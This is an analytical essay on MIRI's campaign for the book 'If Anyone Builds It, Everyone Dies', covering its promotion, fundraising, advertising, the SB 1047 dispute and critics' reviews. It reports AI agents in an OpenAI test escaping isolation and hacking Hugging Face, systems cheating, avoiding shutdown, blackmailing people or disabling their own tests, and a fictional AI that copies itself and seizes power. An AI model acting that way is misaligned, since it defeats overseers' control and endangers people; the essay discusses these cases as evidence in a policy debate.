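Bestseller lists count preorders together with first-week sales, so MIRI spent the summer asking supporters to order early. In a newsletter from mid-2025, it offered them two online events: a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and a question session with the book's two authors. It also ran a competition to design advertisements for the book. On launch day, it asked readers to buy copies as Christmas presents, post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, and make videos about the book's ideas. It gave reading groups a list of discussion questions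 and offered them help, possibly including free copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book short by moving the complications to the online supplement. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the law and national security site Lawfare, described a book for a broad audience backed by extensive online answers to objections. A curious reader can finish the book in a few evenings and go online if still skeptical. But a reviewer who judges only the printed pages will find gaps that Yudkowsky and Soares think they have filled online.

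MIRI also published an annotated draft treaty on the website to coincide with the launch. Its technical governance team, which studies how a halt could work, later developed the treaty into a full draft international agreement. The agreement would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The team thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but conceded that the political will was missing. Advocates can at least point to such a draft when people say that a global halt is too vague to discuss.

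Little, Brown published the book in the United States on September 16, and the British edition followed two days later. Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky in *The New York Times* and interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*. *The Atlantic* ran a long excerpt from the second chapter. Soares went on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Over the following weeks Yudkowsky, Soares or both also appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, *Breaking Points* and a program with the science educator Hank Green. Few political causes are given airtime by both Bannon and Klein, and MIRI needs that breadth because the kind of agreement it wants would have to survive changes of government.

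The tour relied heavily on Yudkowsky, although MIRI had decided in 2024 not to invest in his personal fame. By the middle of 2026, MIRI was relying more on other spokespeople. The media highlights in its newsletter for that quarter feature only Soares and Bourgon, whose appearances included a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, a CNBC summit for chief executives and a segment on Fox News. MIRI reported that Tyson ended the debate by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

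### How many people it reached

Shortly after its release, the book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* combined nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover list, according to MIRI's March 2026 newsletter. MIRI wrote there that the book might never have made the list without its supporters' help. The positions therefore partly reflect how well MIRI organized people who already agreed with it. MIRI has not reported how many copies were sold, so it is hard to say how far sales went beyond that group.

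*The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible each named the book one of the best of 2025. Those choices are better evidence of outside interest than preorders, since a preorder drive can't produce them. In its fundraising post that December, MIRI (2025) acknowledged that reviews were split, with some journalists calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

Interviews probably reached more people than the book did. In the same post, MIRI wrote both that millions of people had viewed the authors' appearances and that the appearances had received millions of views. The second claim can mean fewer people, because one person who watches five interviews adds five views. Many viewers also saw a host argue with the authors for an hour, and view counts don't show whom they believed.

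By mid-2026 readers could buy the book in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. MIRI regards a global audience as a first step toward the political will for international coordination. The Mandarin edition probably matters most for that purpose, since an effective halt to AI development would need China to join.

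### What it cost, and what donors gave

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which was within its usual range. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, with the peak in 2020, when the research team was at its largest. MIRI paid for the campaign mainly by doing less other work. It has not said how much of the $7.1 million went to the book, but it has said that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. The authors had warned before publication that they would never "see a dime" unless the book dramatically exceeded their expectations.

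In December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made earlier ones unnecessary. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted enough in reserve to cover two years of spending, which left it $6 million short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on extinction risk, promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations dollar for dollar.

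| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $4.4 million | just over $1.8 million |
| Matching grant | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Total | $6.0 million | about $3.4 million |

MIRI announced that supporters had helped it raise "just over $1.8M" and secure all the matching funds. The $1.8 million must exclude the matching grant, though MIRI did not spell this out, because donors had to give at least $1.6 million to secure the whole grant, and that plus the match comes to $3.2 million. So donors gave about 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them. With the match, MIRI would have started 2026 with about $13.4 million, enough for about 20 months at its planned rate of spending.

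MIRI had written that it didn't know how many of its old funders would pay for communications and policy work, and that the fundraiser would be especially important for its plans. The result looks lukewarm for an organization that had published a bestseller three months earlier, though MIRI had not asked for money in so long that it had no recent total for comparison. In December MIRI was unsure whether it could hire one or two people for communications or many more, but by March the team had grown from 5 people to 13. A few months later MIRI reported further "generous donations" that would allow bolder plans.

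### Films, news and marches in 2026

After the book, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences. The first large test of this plan was *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened on March 26, 2026. In the film, director Daniel Roher and his wife prepare for a baby as he tries to find out whether AI will turn out all right. MIRI had no part in making the film, though the filmmakers interviewed two of its staff, including Yudkowsky. MIRI put the film in the same tier as its own book and promoted it similarly. It urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, because a strong opening leads more theaters to show a film, and said it might help pay for people to book whole theaters.

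The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that the filmmakers told MIRI this was more than the average documentary earns in its entire run. MIRI added that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass" and turned to promoting it on the streaming service Peacock. It also wrote a Q&A for viewers new to the subject, covering some points it wished the film had treated in more detail.

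Other people made videos based on the book. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, made one inspired by the chapter on why alignment is unusually hard. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made another covering the book's disaster scenario and main arguments. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* links to more from the authors and to several critiques of the book. MIRI gives up some control over the message this way, but it reaches other channels' audiences, and MIRI thinks people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust.

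In mid-2026, MIRI announced its own new channel, AI StopWatch. Its writers post news and commentary on AI seven days a week, with a daily digest and a podcast. They cover jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI expected the range of topics to surprise its longtime readers. It said it hoped the wider coverage would attract people who don't already worry about extinction, and that they would then be more inclined to consider its view of the long-term risks.

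MIRI's commentary on jobs and privacy resembles the approach the PauseAI organizer had given up, which was to recruit people through familiar worries. But MIRI says openly that extinction is its main concern and presents the commentary as its writers' honest opinions, which is still candor by Soares's definition. The artists who ignored PauseAI's material are a reason to doubt that readers will move from these familiar worries to concern about extinction.

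MIRI continued to make its full demand elsewhere. In the same quarter, its article in *The Hill*, a newspaper widely read in Congress, called on the US government to lead the coordination of a global halt to frontier AI development.

MIRI also moved toward street protest, which it had declined to fund in 2024. Soares planned to speak at a march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, where another group, Stop the AI Race, asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing if every other major developer did the same. On the book's website, people can pledge to join a march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The organizers will set a date only if 100,000 people pledge. This condition spares MIRI an embarrassingly small turnout, but it also means the march may never happen.

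### The November advertisement

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with an agency called Don't Panic. The idea comes from the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. On the campaign's website, *Do not accept*, visitors learn what AI companies have "signed you up for", in five terms:

1. AI is already escaping its makers' control.
2. The makers don't understand how it works.
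3. They keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. It will very likely kill everyone.
5. They can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

Each term comes with sources, and at the end visitors can add their names to a public refusal.

The first term is based on an incident from the summer of 2026. During a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet set up a message board. Around 700 of them then helped to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran their own code on its machines. In 2024, MIRI had declined to build frightening demonstrations of its own. The OpenAI accident served as one, and MIRI put it at the top of the list.

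MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. On November 10, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the investment in *rcc's Shortform* but doubted that it would persuade anyone new to the subject. The film presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love but gives no reason to believe this. It doesn't define the word, and rcc wrote that the website doesn't either. Some viewers may think it means "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for AI in general.

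rcc had no objection to an appeal to emotion. The complaint was that the emotion in the film attaches to the wrong thing. Viewers feel that human extinction would be terrible, which almost all of them believed already, and then hear that they should oppose superintelligence. The film skips the step between the two, and for an ordinary person that step is far from obvious. To learn why superintelligence would lead to extinction, a viewer has to visit the website, and rcc compared this to an advertisement claiming that scientists are trying to kill you and inviting you to read more online.

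Two people defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought that many viewers already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from *The Terminator*, so they can fill in the missing step themselves. He added that people who like arguments already have plenty of introductions, and that many others respond better when the feeling comes first. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people who see no advertisements assume that few care. rcc replied to Biddulph that the public's picture of AI comes mostly from bad help-desk chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem remote.

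Nobody in the exchange had data on viewers. Herd's argument holds even if rcc is right, because an advertisement can show that a cause has money and supporters without explaining the cause. But rcc's objection does show a limit of candor. The campaign describes the danger as nearly as great as MIRI believes it is, and a viewer can learn exactly what MIRI thinks and still have no reason to agree. Most of the book is about the reasons to agree. The number of people who sign the refusal won't settle the disagreement, because it will include both people the film persuaded and people who were already worried.

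### MIRI's own verdict

In its December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI called the book "a pretty significant splash" but said its goal was a world in which people understand the situation and respond to it adequately, not media coverage. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence but saw promising signs. It reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, and that friends and strangers seemed more aware of the issue and took it more seriously. It also said talks with policymakers had become more productive, though it could not yet tell how much of this would turn into action.

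All of these signs concern awareness, and most are the impressions of people who had just spent 18 months on the project. AI also improved a great deal in 2025, which would have brought more coverage and made officials more receptive even without the book. In the same post, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which communications and arguments work, which suggests that nobody had that job during the launch.

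On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers tend to compare charities by measurable results, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI wants the freedom to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific known product should give MIRI less money.

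The commenter then asked which projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had achieved their goals and that those goals were worthwhile. Speaking personally, the employee answered that "The book feels like a slam dunk", but did not say what would have counted as a failure. The employee also said that projects need an owner with a clear vision, that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often, and that MIRI's internal estimates of success are fairly well calibrated. The employee apologized that this was "sort of useless".

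The employee's general defense is reasonable. If MIRI had funded only projects with measurable results, it would probably never have written a popular book. But a donor can accept that a project is unlikely to succeed and still want to know how to recognize success. The book met its most immediate goal of becoming a bestseller and getting its authors onto large programs. MIRI's actual goal is a halt, and it had offered no way to measure progress on the several steps in between.

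MIRI marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. The accompanying post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), briefly recalled the book's success, then reviewed the year and how the book had aged. It described programmers handing over hours of work to AI agents, and Anthropic finding that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. It gave the most space to the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. According to the post, OpenAI did not admit what had happened until the end of July, and outside investigators found in August that the affair was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

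These events fit the book's claim that developers cannot reliably choose what their systems will pursue. They provide much less evidence about the final step of its argument, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because the systems involved were far weaker than a superintelligence and people were able to stop them. They also make it harder to credit the book with the change in public mood, since a person who began to worry about AI in August 2026 may have read the book or only the news.

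Interest in MIRI's message had not faded by then. In October Gioino wrote about Soares for *Fortune*, with a headline about his retirement savings. That autumn MIRI posted "Meeting the moment", which its updates page introduces with the words "The global conversation on AI has begun." The introduction also mentions Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of rogue AI incidents, but not the book.

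## Allies who would fit the message to the listener

Some people who fear an AI takeover don't think a speaker should always state that fear in full. They don't want anyone to lie, but they think a speaker should start from what the listener already believes, and that the speaker's own greatest fear may not be the best opening with a senator. Buck Shlegeris argued for much of this in a long exchange with Soares under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His group, Redwood Research, studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned, so he takes the danger seriously.

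### What the listener finds obvious

Soares had written that people respond better to a speaker who treats the danger as obvious than to one who seems ashamed of it. Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. He reasoned that a confident speaker shows they will be fine whatever the listener says, which lets the listener relax and raise their real objections. But he thought it was generally a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, has misjudged how many people agree, or is an ideologue. They also find it harder to say that the claim isn't obvious and ask for the reasons.

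Shlegeris wanted people to speak differently depending on whether the audience already agrees with a claim, already disagrees, feels unsure, or has never thought about it. When he talks about AI, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". A listener can come to believe that AI will change everything just by following the news. The takeover argument also requires claims about the goals of systems that nobody has built yet, so a speaker who presents both ideas as one may lose a listener who was ready to accept the first.

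He offered one of his own talks as a warning. He had meant to explain his views and invite pushback, but a blog post criticized him for acting as if weird beliefs were obvious. He thought he probably hadn't made it clear enough that he wanted objections.

Soares accepted most of this. He agreed that keeping track of what the other person believes is usually helpful and kind, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend that a claim was obvious. He was thinking partly of his friends in policy, who he thinks "cede far too much social ground". He said many people in Washington treat the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger, as the scientific consensus, opposed by a few radicals. Soares thinks the consensus is much closer to "there's actually a pretty big problem here". He added that disagreement among the experts should make people more worried, because it suggests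 that researchers have come this far without really knowing what they are doing.

The two positions are compatible up to this point. A speaker can tell a senator that many leading researchers are alarmed and still present the takeover argument as one the senator may doubt. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courageous statements use "I", while his cowardly ones use phrases that presume agreement, such as "we can all agree". The first-person statements leave the listener free to disagree, which is close to what Shlegeris asked for.

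A third participant thought the two men were arguing about different things, Shlegeris about how confident a speaker sounds and Soares about "frank futuristicness", the commenter's term for how openly a speaker describes the strange future they fear. A lobbyist with far too much of it tells lawmakers about nanobots turning the universe into paperclips. One with far too little compares AI to untested vaccines and won't give a single example of the danger in case it sounds like science fiction. The commenter thought most people were far below the best level of frankness.

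Shlegeris still rejected the general rule. The only thesis he could find in the essay was that in politics you should always tell people how the issue looks to you, regardless of the Overton window or what style would persuade the particular listener. He called the strong version "obviously false", but allowed that it might be good advice for Soares, whose personality it suits, and perhaps for most of the people they both know. That is a large concession, because many of those people are the ones Soares was addressing. It doesn't cover people who are very good at judging an audience, as some of the best lobbyists presumably are.

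Soares's dinner anecdote can't show which way of voicing the fear works better, since nobody there tried two ways and compared them. Shlegeris added that the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were already "totally happy" to call it ridiculous that AI companies face no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares replied that even this sentence was cowardly, because "extreme risks" lets the speaker treat the danger as tiny at one time and large at another.

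If Shlegeris is also right that better AI explains Washington's new openness, then both blunt and cautious speakers met friendlier audiences in 2025, and a warm reception for the blunt ones is weak evidence that bluntness helped. Soares gave more credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown, and to the people who described those experiments frankly to Congress.

### Saying "stop" at 25%

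People with lower estimates of the danger have a problem that better wording can't fix. The commenter who put the danger at 25% would not tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without also saying what the coalition to stop it should demand. That commenter brought up the Iranian leftists who helped overthrow the Shah. The clerics who replaced him later jailed and executed many of them.

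Some invented figures show why the estimate matters so much. Suppose a halt can go well, leaving a 5% chance of catastrophe, or badly, leaving a 40% chance, perhaps because the careful developers stop and the reckless ones carry on. If *p* is the chance that it goes well, the risk with a halt is:

0.05*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

For someone who puts the risk without a halt at 25%, this is an improvement only if *p* is above about 43%. For someone who puts it at 95%, even the bad halt cuts the risk by more than half. That person would probably put the risk under a bad halt higher than 40%, but it would have to exceed 95% before stopping could be a mistake. So Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike someone at 25%, can call for a halt without worrying much about which kind they will get.

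Another commenter replied that many people who fear extinction do wish AI development would stop, and think the present situation is crazy, but have complicated views about how to stop it. They end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they would rather continue with some safeguards, so outsiders never hear that they wish it would stop. The commenter at 25% admitted to sometimes making this mistake and was now trying to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

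They still objected to calling AI development "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management". They wrote that no normal standard covers the future of humanity, and that the phrase should sound as silly as it would have in a debate over whether to join the Second World War.

A speaker can say both that AI development should ideally stop and that many ways of stopping it would be harmful. This meets Soares's standard, since both are true, but it is less likely to rally support because it gives legislators a respectable reason to do nothing. MIRI's draft treaty provides the requested details, but it can't reassure someone who expects governments to adopt a different and worse version once stopping AI becomes popular.

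### The Center for AI Safety's advice

The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organized the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, teaches a gentler approach. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives its readers six pieces of advice:

1. Start with shared values. Nobody wants their car to blow up, and concern about AI is also concern that technology should work as intended.
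2. Skip the jargon. Talk about "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment".
3. Stay grounded. Avoid hyperbole and point to real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that tricked executives or AIs that blackmailed people despite safety training.
4. Tell the story of how you came to worry about AI, and don't recite a script.
5. Listen first. Someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control over their own life, which leads naturally to the loss of human control in general.
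6. Keep it constructive, because people with no source of hope just feel hopeless.

Fitting the message to the listener doesn't require hiding the danger. The Center tells people to use the blunter phrase "human extinction" where specialists would say "existential risk". It summarizes the problem by saying that many experts expect AIs far smarter than humans soon, and that there is a good chance people won't be able to control them. Soares could agree with that summary, although he would want to add that losing control would lead to extinction.

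Soares and the Center differ on when to raise the central danger and how to treat uncertainty. Soares wants speakers to name the danger plainly, while the Center warns them against "jumping headfirst" into it. Soares also complains that talk of uncertainty drowns out the main point, but the Center tells people to share their uncertainty because that uncertainty is part of the problem.

The weakest part of the advice is the move from present incidents to future ones, which the Center calls "a small step". The step is fairly small for the blackmail, where an AI did something its makers had tried to prevent and a more capable one might do worse. It is much larger for deepfake fraud, where the software does what the criminal wants, so a listener who worries about deepfakes has no particular reason yet to think an AI would act against everyone's wishes.

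Starting gently also takes time. Two friends can move from talking about unemployment to talking about extinction over several dinners, but a volunteer with fifteen minutes in a congressional office may leave without mentioning extinction. Like MIRI, the Center cites no tests of its advice.

### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 gave the two sides a real case to argue about. The bill began partly with a frank conversation. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander says an acquaintance was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking hard about how he could help.

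The public pitch for the bill was milder. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced it in February 2024, called it a "commonsense measure" to write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

Soares describes SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". This understates it. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to:

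- secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan, all before training began
- test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive
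- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers without retaliation

Companies that run large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The attorney general could have sued violators. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

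Opponents clearly saw SB 1047 as more than a reporting requirement. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter that welcomed the veto, called it "a sweeping bill" no matter how often its supporters said "light touch". It also noted that the bill's rule about identifying customers had barely come up in public debate. This gives some support to Soares's view that people notice when advocates undersell their cause, although the critic noticed the bill's reach rather than a hidden fear of extinction.

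Soares is right that the bill was far from a halt. It would have let developers train models of any size if they took the precautions, and make the first judgment of the danger themselves. He is also right that legislators weakened it. A draft from the spring, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), amended a passage about a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could rule out hazardous capabilities. The earlier text required developers to consider whether they could make that finding, and the amendment only authorized them to. The final bill dropped the determination.

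His main complaint was about what the bill omitted. In its findings, the legislature warns of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, but never mentions extinction. Only the definitions reflect a fear of AI takeover. One of the critical harms is mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from an AI that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The reportable incidents include a model acting without a user's request and the "escape" of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Someone who already feared a takeover would see why those clauses were there, but a legislator who had never heard the argument could easily overlook them.

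### Two readings of the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Soares's friend, who had helped draft it, concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if watered down a little more. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, and the friend took the veto as proof that this advice was completely wrong.

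Soares thought the opponents had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He cited Ted Cruz, who said that regulations would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said they would protect big technology companies from new competitors. He found the mistake understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would seem unlikely to ask for annual reports.

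Neither remark, as Soares quotes it, mentions SB 1047, and neither man had a vote on it. The Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi is a better example because she criticized the bill itself, citing its potential harm to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The education company DeepLearning.AI celebrated the bill's defeat in a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, calling it "anti-innovation" and saying it would not have made anyone safer. These complaints fit Soares's reading, but someone who understood the argument about extinction and thought it was wrong would have made the same ones.

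In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

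Both sides can cite Newsom's veto. His complaint about size has little force against a bill aimed at superintelligence, which would most likely come from the largest training runs. If the drafters had named that danger, he would have had to address it or find another reason. But Newsom also asked for empirical evidence, and he might have found a bill about extinction even easier to veto, because the AI that would cause it doesn't exist yet.

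Readers of Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 disagreed about whether he had found the bill too strong or too weak. JURIST's headline called the bill too broad. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a comment under *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* went through his stated reasons and argued that the bill's weakness was not his real reason for vetoing it.

Newsom may not have vetoed the bill for the reasons he stated. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed a pressure campaign by technology companies that didn't want to be liable for harm their models caused. Shlegeris also thought lobbying had probably persuaded Newsom, and asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it surely would not have. Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier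 to attack and would have had fewer supporters.

SB 1047 had many supporters to lose. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of them, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the screen actors' union, the Iron Workers and the National Organization for Women. Some of these supporters might have stayed for a bill about extinction, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have.

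Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", with rules designed for that danger, and never the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether it would have passed. He remembered telling the drafters at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, and would matter much more if it passed. He warned that this memory could easily be hindsight bias.

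If Soares remembers correctly, the veto didn't test his advice, because he too expected a blunter bill to have worse odds. It was also a weak test of his friend's view. Large majorities had already approved the bill, so "slightly too controversial" is a claim about how much one governor would tolerate, and that governor made only one decision. Soares conceded that he and his friend had each made the veto fit what they already thought, which meant that it didn't help decide between their views.

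This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the bill was for. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of everything he would want. Anyone who agrees has good reason to protect its chances of passing, even if that means speaking somewhat less clearly. Soares judges the bill more by what it taught people about AI, and thinks its effect was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thinks it may have helped turn Cruz, Vance, Newsom and Pelosi against regulation. He also suspects it gave the impression that serious people don't talk about AI killing everyone and that annual safety reports would solve much of the problem.

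Newsom's message gives him some support. The governor credited SB 1047 with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, but the "rapidly evolving risks" he listed were ones such as deepfakes, lost privacy, threats to infrastructure and disruption to jobs, and they did not include extinction. A bill that named extinction might have made Newsom discuss it, or might have let him dismiss the whole bill as science fiction.

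People who prefer coalitions got a better example in 2025, when opponents defeated a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* noted that many of the winning groups cared about child safety and other near-term problems, and said a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. On this account, people who feared extinction won because stronger groups happened to want the same thing. The article warned that those groups' interests often won't align with AI safety. A global halt to frontier AI is also a much bigger thing to ask a child-safety group to support than the defeat of a moratorium.

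## Critics who say the confidence is not earned

Shlegeris and the Center for AI Safety mostly question how MIRI delivers its message, but other critics question the message itself, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer than the evidence allows. If these critics are right, the pair's bluntness only helps spread a mistake. The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are a good test of this charge because many of the harshest came from people who fear AI themselves.

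### The argument under review

The book makes MIRI's usual argument, with comparisons for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that companies grow AI. Kraus picks out their comparison that engineers understand the numbers inside a model about as well as parents understand how a baby's genes will shape its behavior.

The next step in the argument is that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things. A chess program, for example, protects its queen because that helps it win, so in a thin sense it wants to win. But the training doesn't determine what the system will want. Evolution favored people who survived and had children, and people ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire tastes that match helpfulness only in the situations it encountered in training.

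Yudkowsky and Soares liken a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They think humanity gets only one try at building a superintelligence safely, and they compare the task to building space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, nuclear reactors, which can run away faster than their operators can react, and secure computers, which have to withstand intelligent attackers. Three chapters of their book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

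### An old case and a new kind of AI

Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, criticized the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*. She says roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a case Yudkowsky made mostly between 2005 and 2008, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand and predicted disaster. Companies now grow AI from data, and he still predicts disaster, partly because AI is grown rather than built by hand. Collier suspects that he and Soares use facts about modern AI when those facts help them and rely on pure reasoning when they don't. She also thinks they dismiss a field of safety researchers who believe that work on existing systems can help with later ones.

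One of Collier's examples is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a sign that AI develops in strange ways. Collier answers that jealousy is hardly an alien motive, that AI learns from human writing, and that developers have since made such open hostility "vanishingly rare". She agrees that the fixes may fail on stronger systems, but thinks an honest account would have mentioned them, which seems fair.

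Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, remembers the old argument differently in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He says Yudkowsky's point was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would arrive at them, which would be a problem for both hand-built and trained AI. Harms also denies that developers have solved alignment even for current models, which sometimes feed users' delusions or quietly disable the tests their code is supposed to pass. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, since a conclusion that never depended on the technology can survive a change in it. But a reader may still wonder what discovery since 2008 would have made Yudkowsky less worried.

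The larger dispute is about whether researchers will get only one try at making a powerful AI safe. Collier argues that near-certainty of extinction is justified only if AI jumps suddenly from manageable to unstoppable, because with gradual improvement researchers could learn from failures on weak systems and do better on the next ones. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth, where everything engineers know about spacecraft would help but they would still get only one chance. He considers work on today's AI relevant but nowhere near sufficient.

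Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gives a better comparison for gradual progress in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but the general's conduct with ten soldiers is poor evidence of what he will do once he has enough to win.

Steady progress can still end in a test that nobody could rehearse. But a ruler who watched a general every day, and replaced him at the first sign of disloyalty, would be safer than one who gave him an army on the first day. The two sides disagree about how much safer, and an analogy can't settle that.

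In a reply under Harms's post, Collier admitted that she had overstated how much the book relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at runaway speed. In the story, Sable doesn't do this until it already controls the planet. But Collier still thought the story needed a jump in capability, because Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and comes up with a workable plan to escape. Another commenter answered that real training runs already combine several advances at once and produce jumps of about that size.

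She added that she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms then conceded that the actual book fails to show that death is certain. He also called it "dumb" to defend the title by saying that it covers only current alignment techniques. The outcome depends on how good those techniques are when someone builds superintelligence, and he doesn't think that is easy to predict. This is a large concession from a MIRI researcher, because limiting the claim to current techniques makes it much easier to defend. That limit also makes the claim less useful for predicting what will happen, especially if it excludes a lot of new research.

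### Three questions without answers

Kraus also faults the argument. In his *Lawfare* review, he says it leaves three questions open.

The first is how hard alignment is. The supplement to the book lists ways in which superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were preceded by lethal explosives, while the precursors to superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants. He also considers evolution an imperfect comparison, because no engineer was there to pause it, test the results and make changes. His main reason for optimism is that people could use weaker AI to help align stronger AI.

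MIRI has little faith in using AI to solve alignment. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, guesses that a slightly superhuman AI given the task would be stumped, work against its makers, be confidently wrong, or visibly make no progress. On this view, an AI clever enough to do the work would also be clever enough to notice that its goals conflict with ours. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review on LessWrong, objects that people can trust different AIs with different things, as they do with one another, and that the book asserts an impossibility "without much of an argument". Bensinger's list is complete only if no AI is ever both useful enough and safe enough to do the work. He may be right, but he calls this his "basic guess", which is not enough to support a claim of near certainty.

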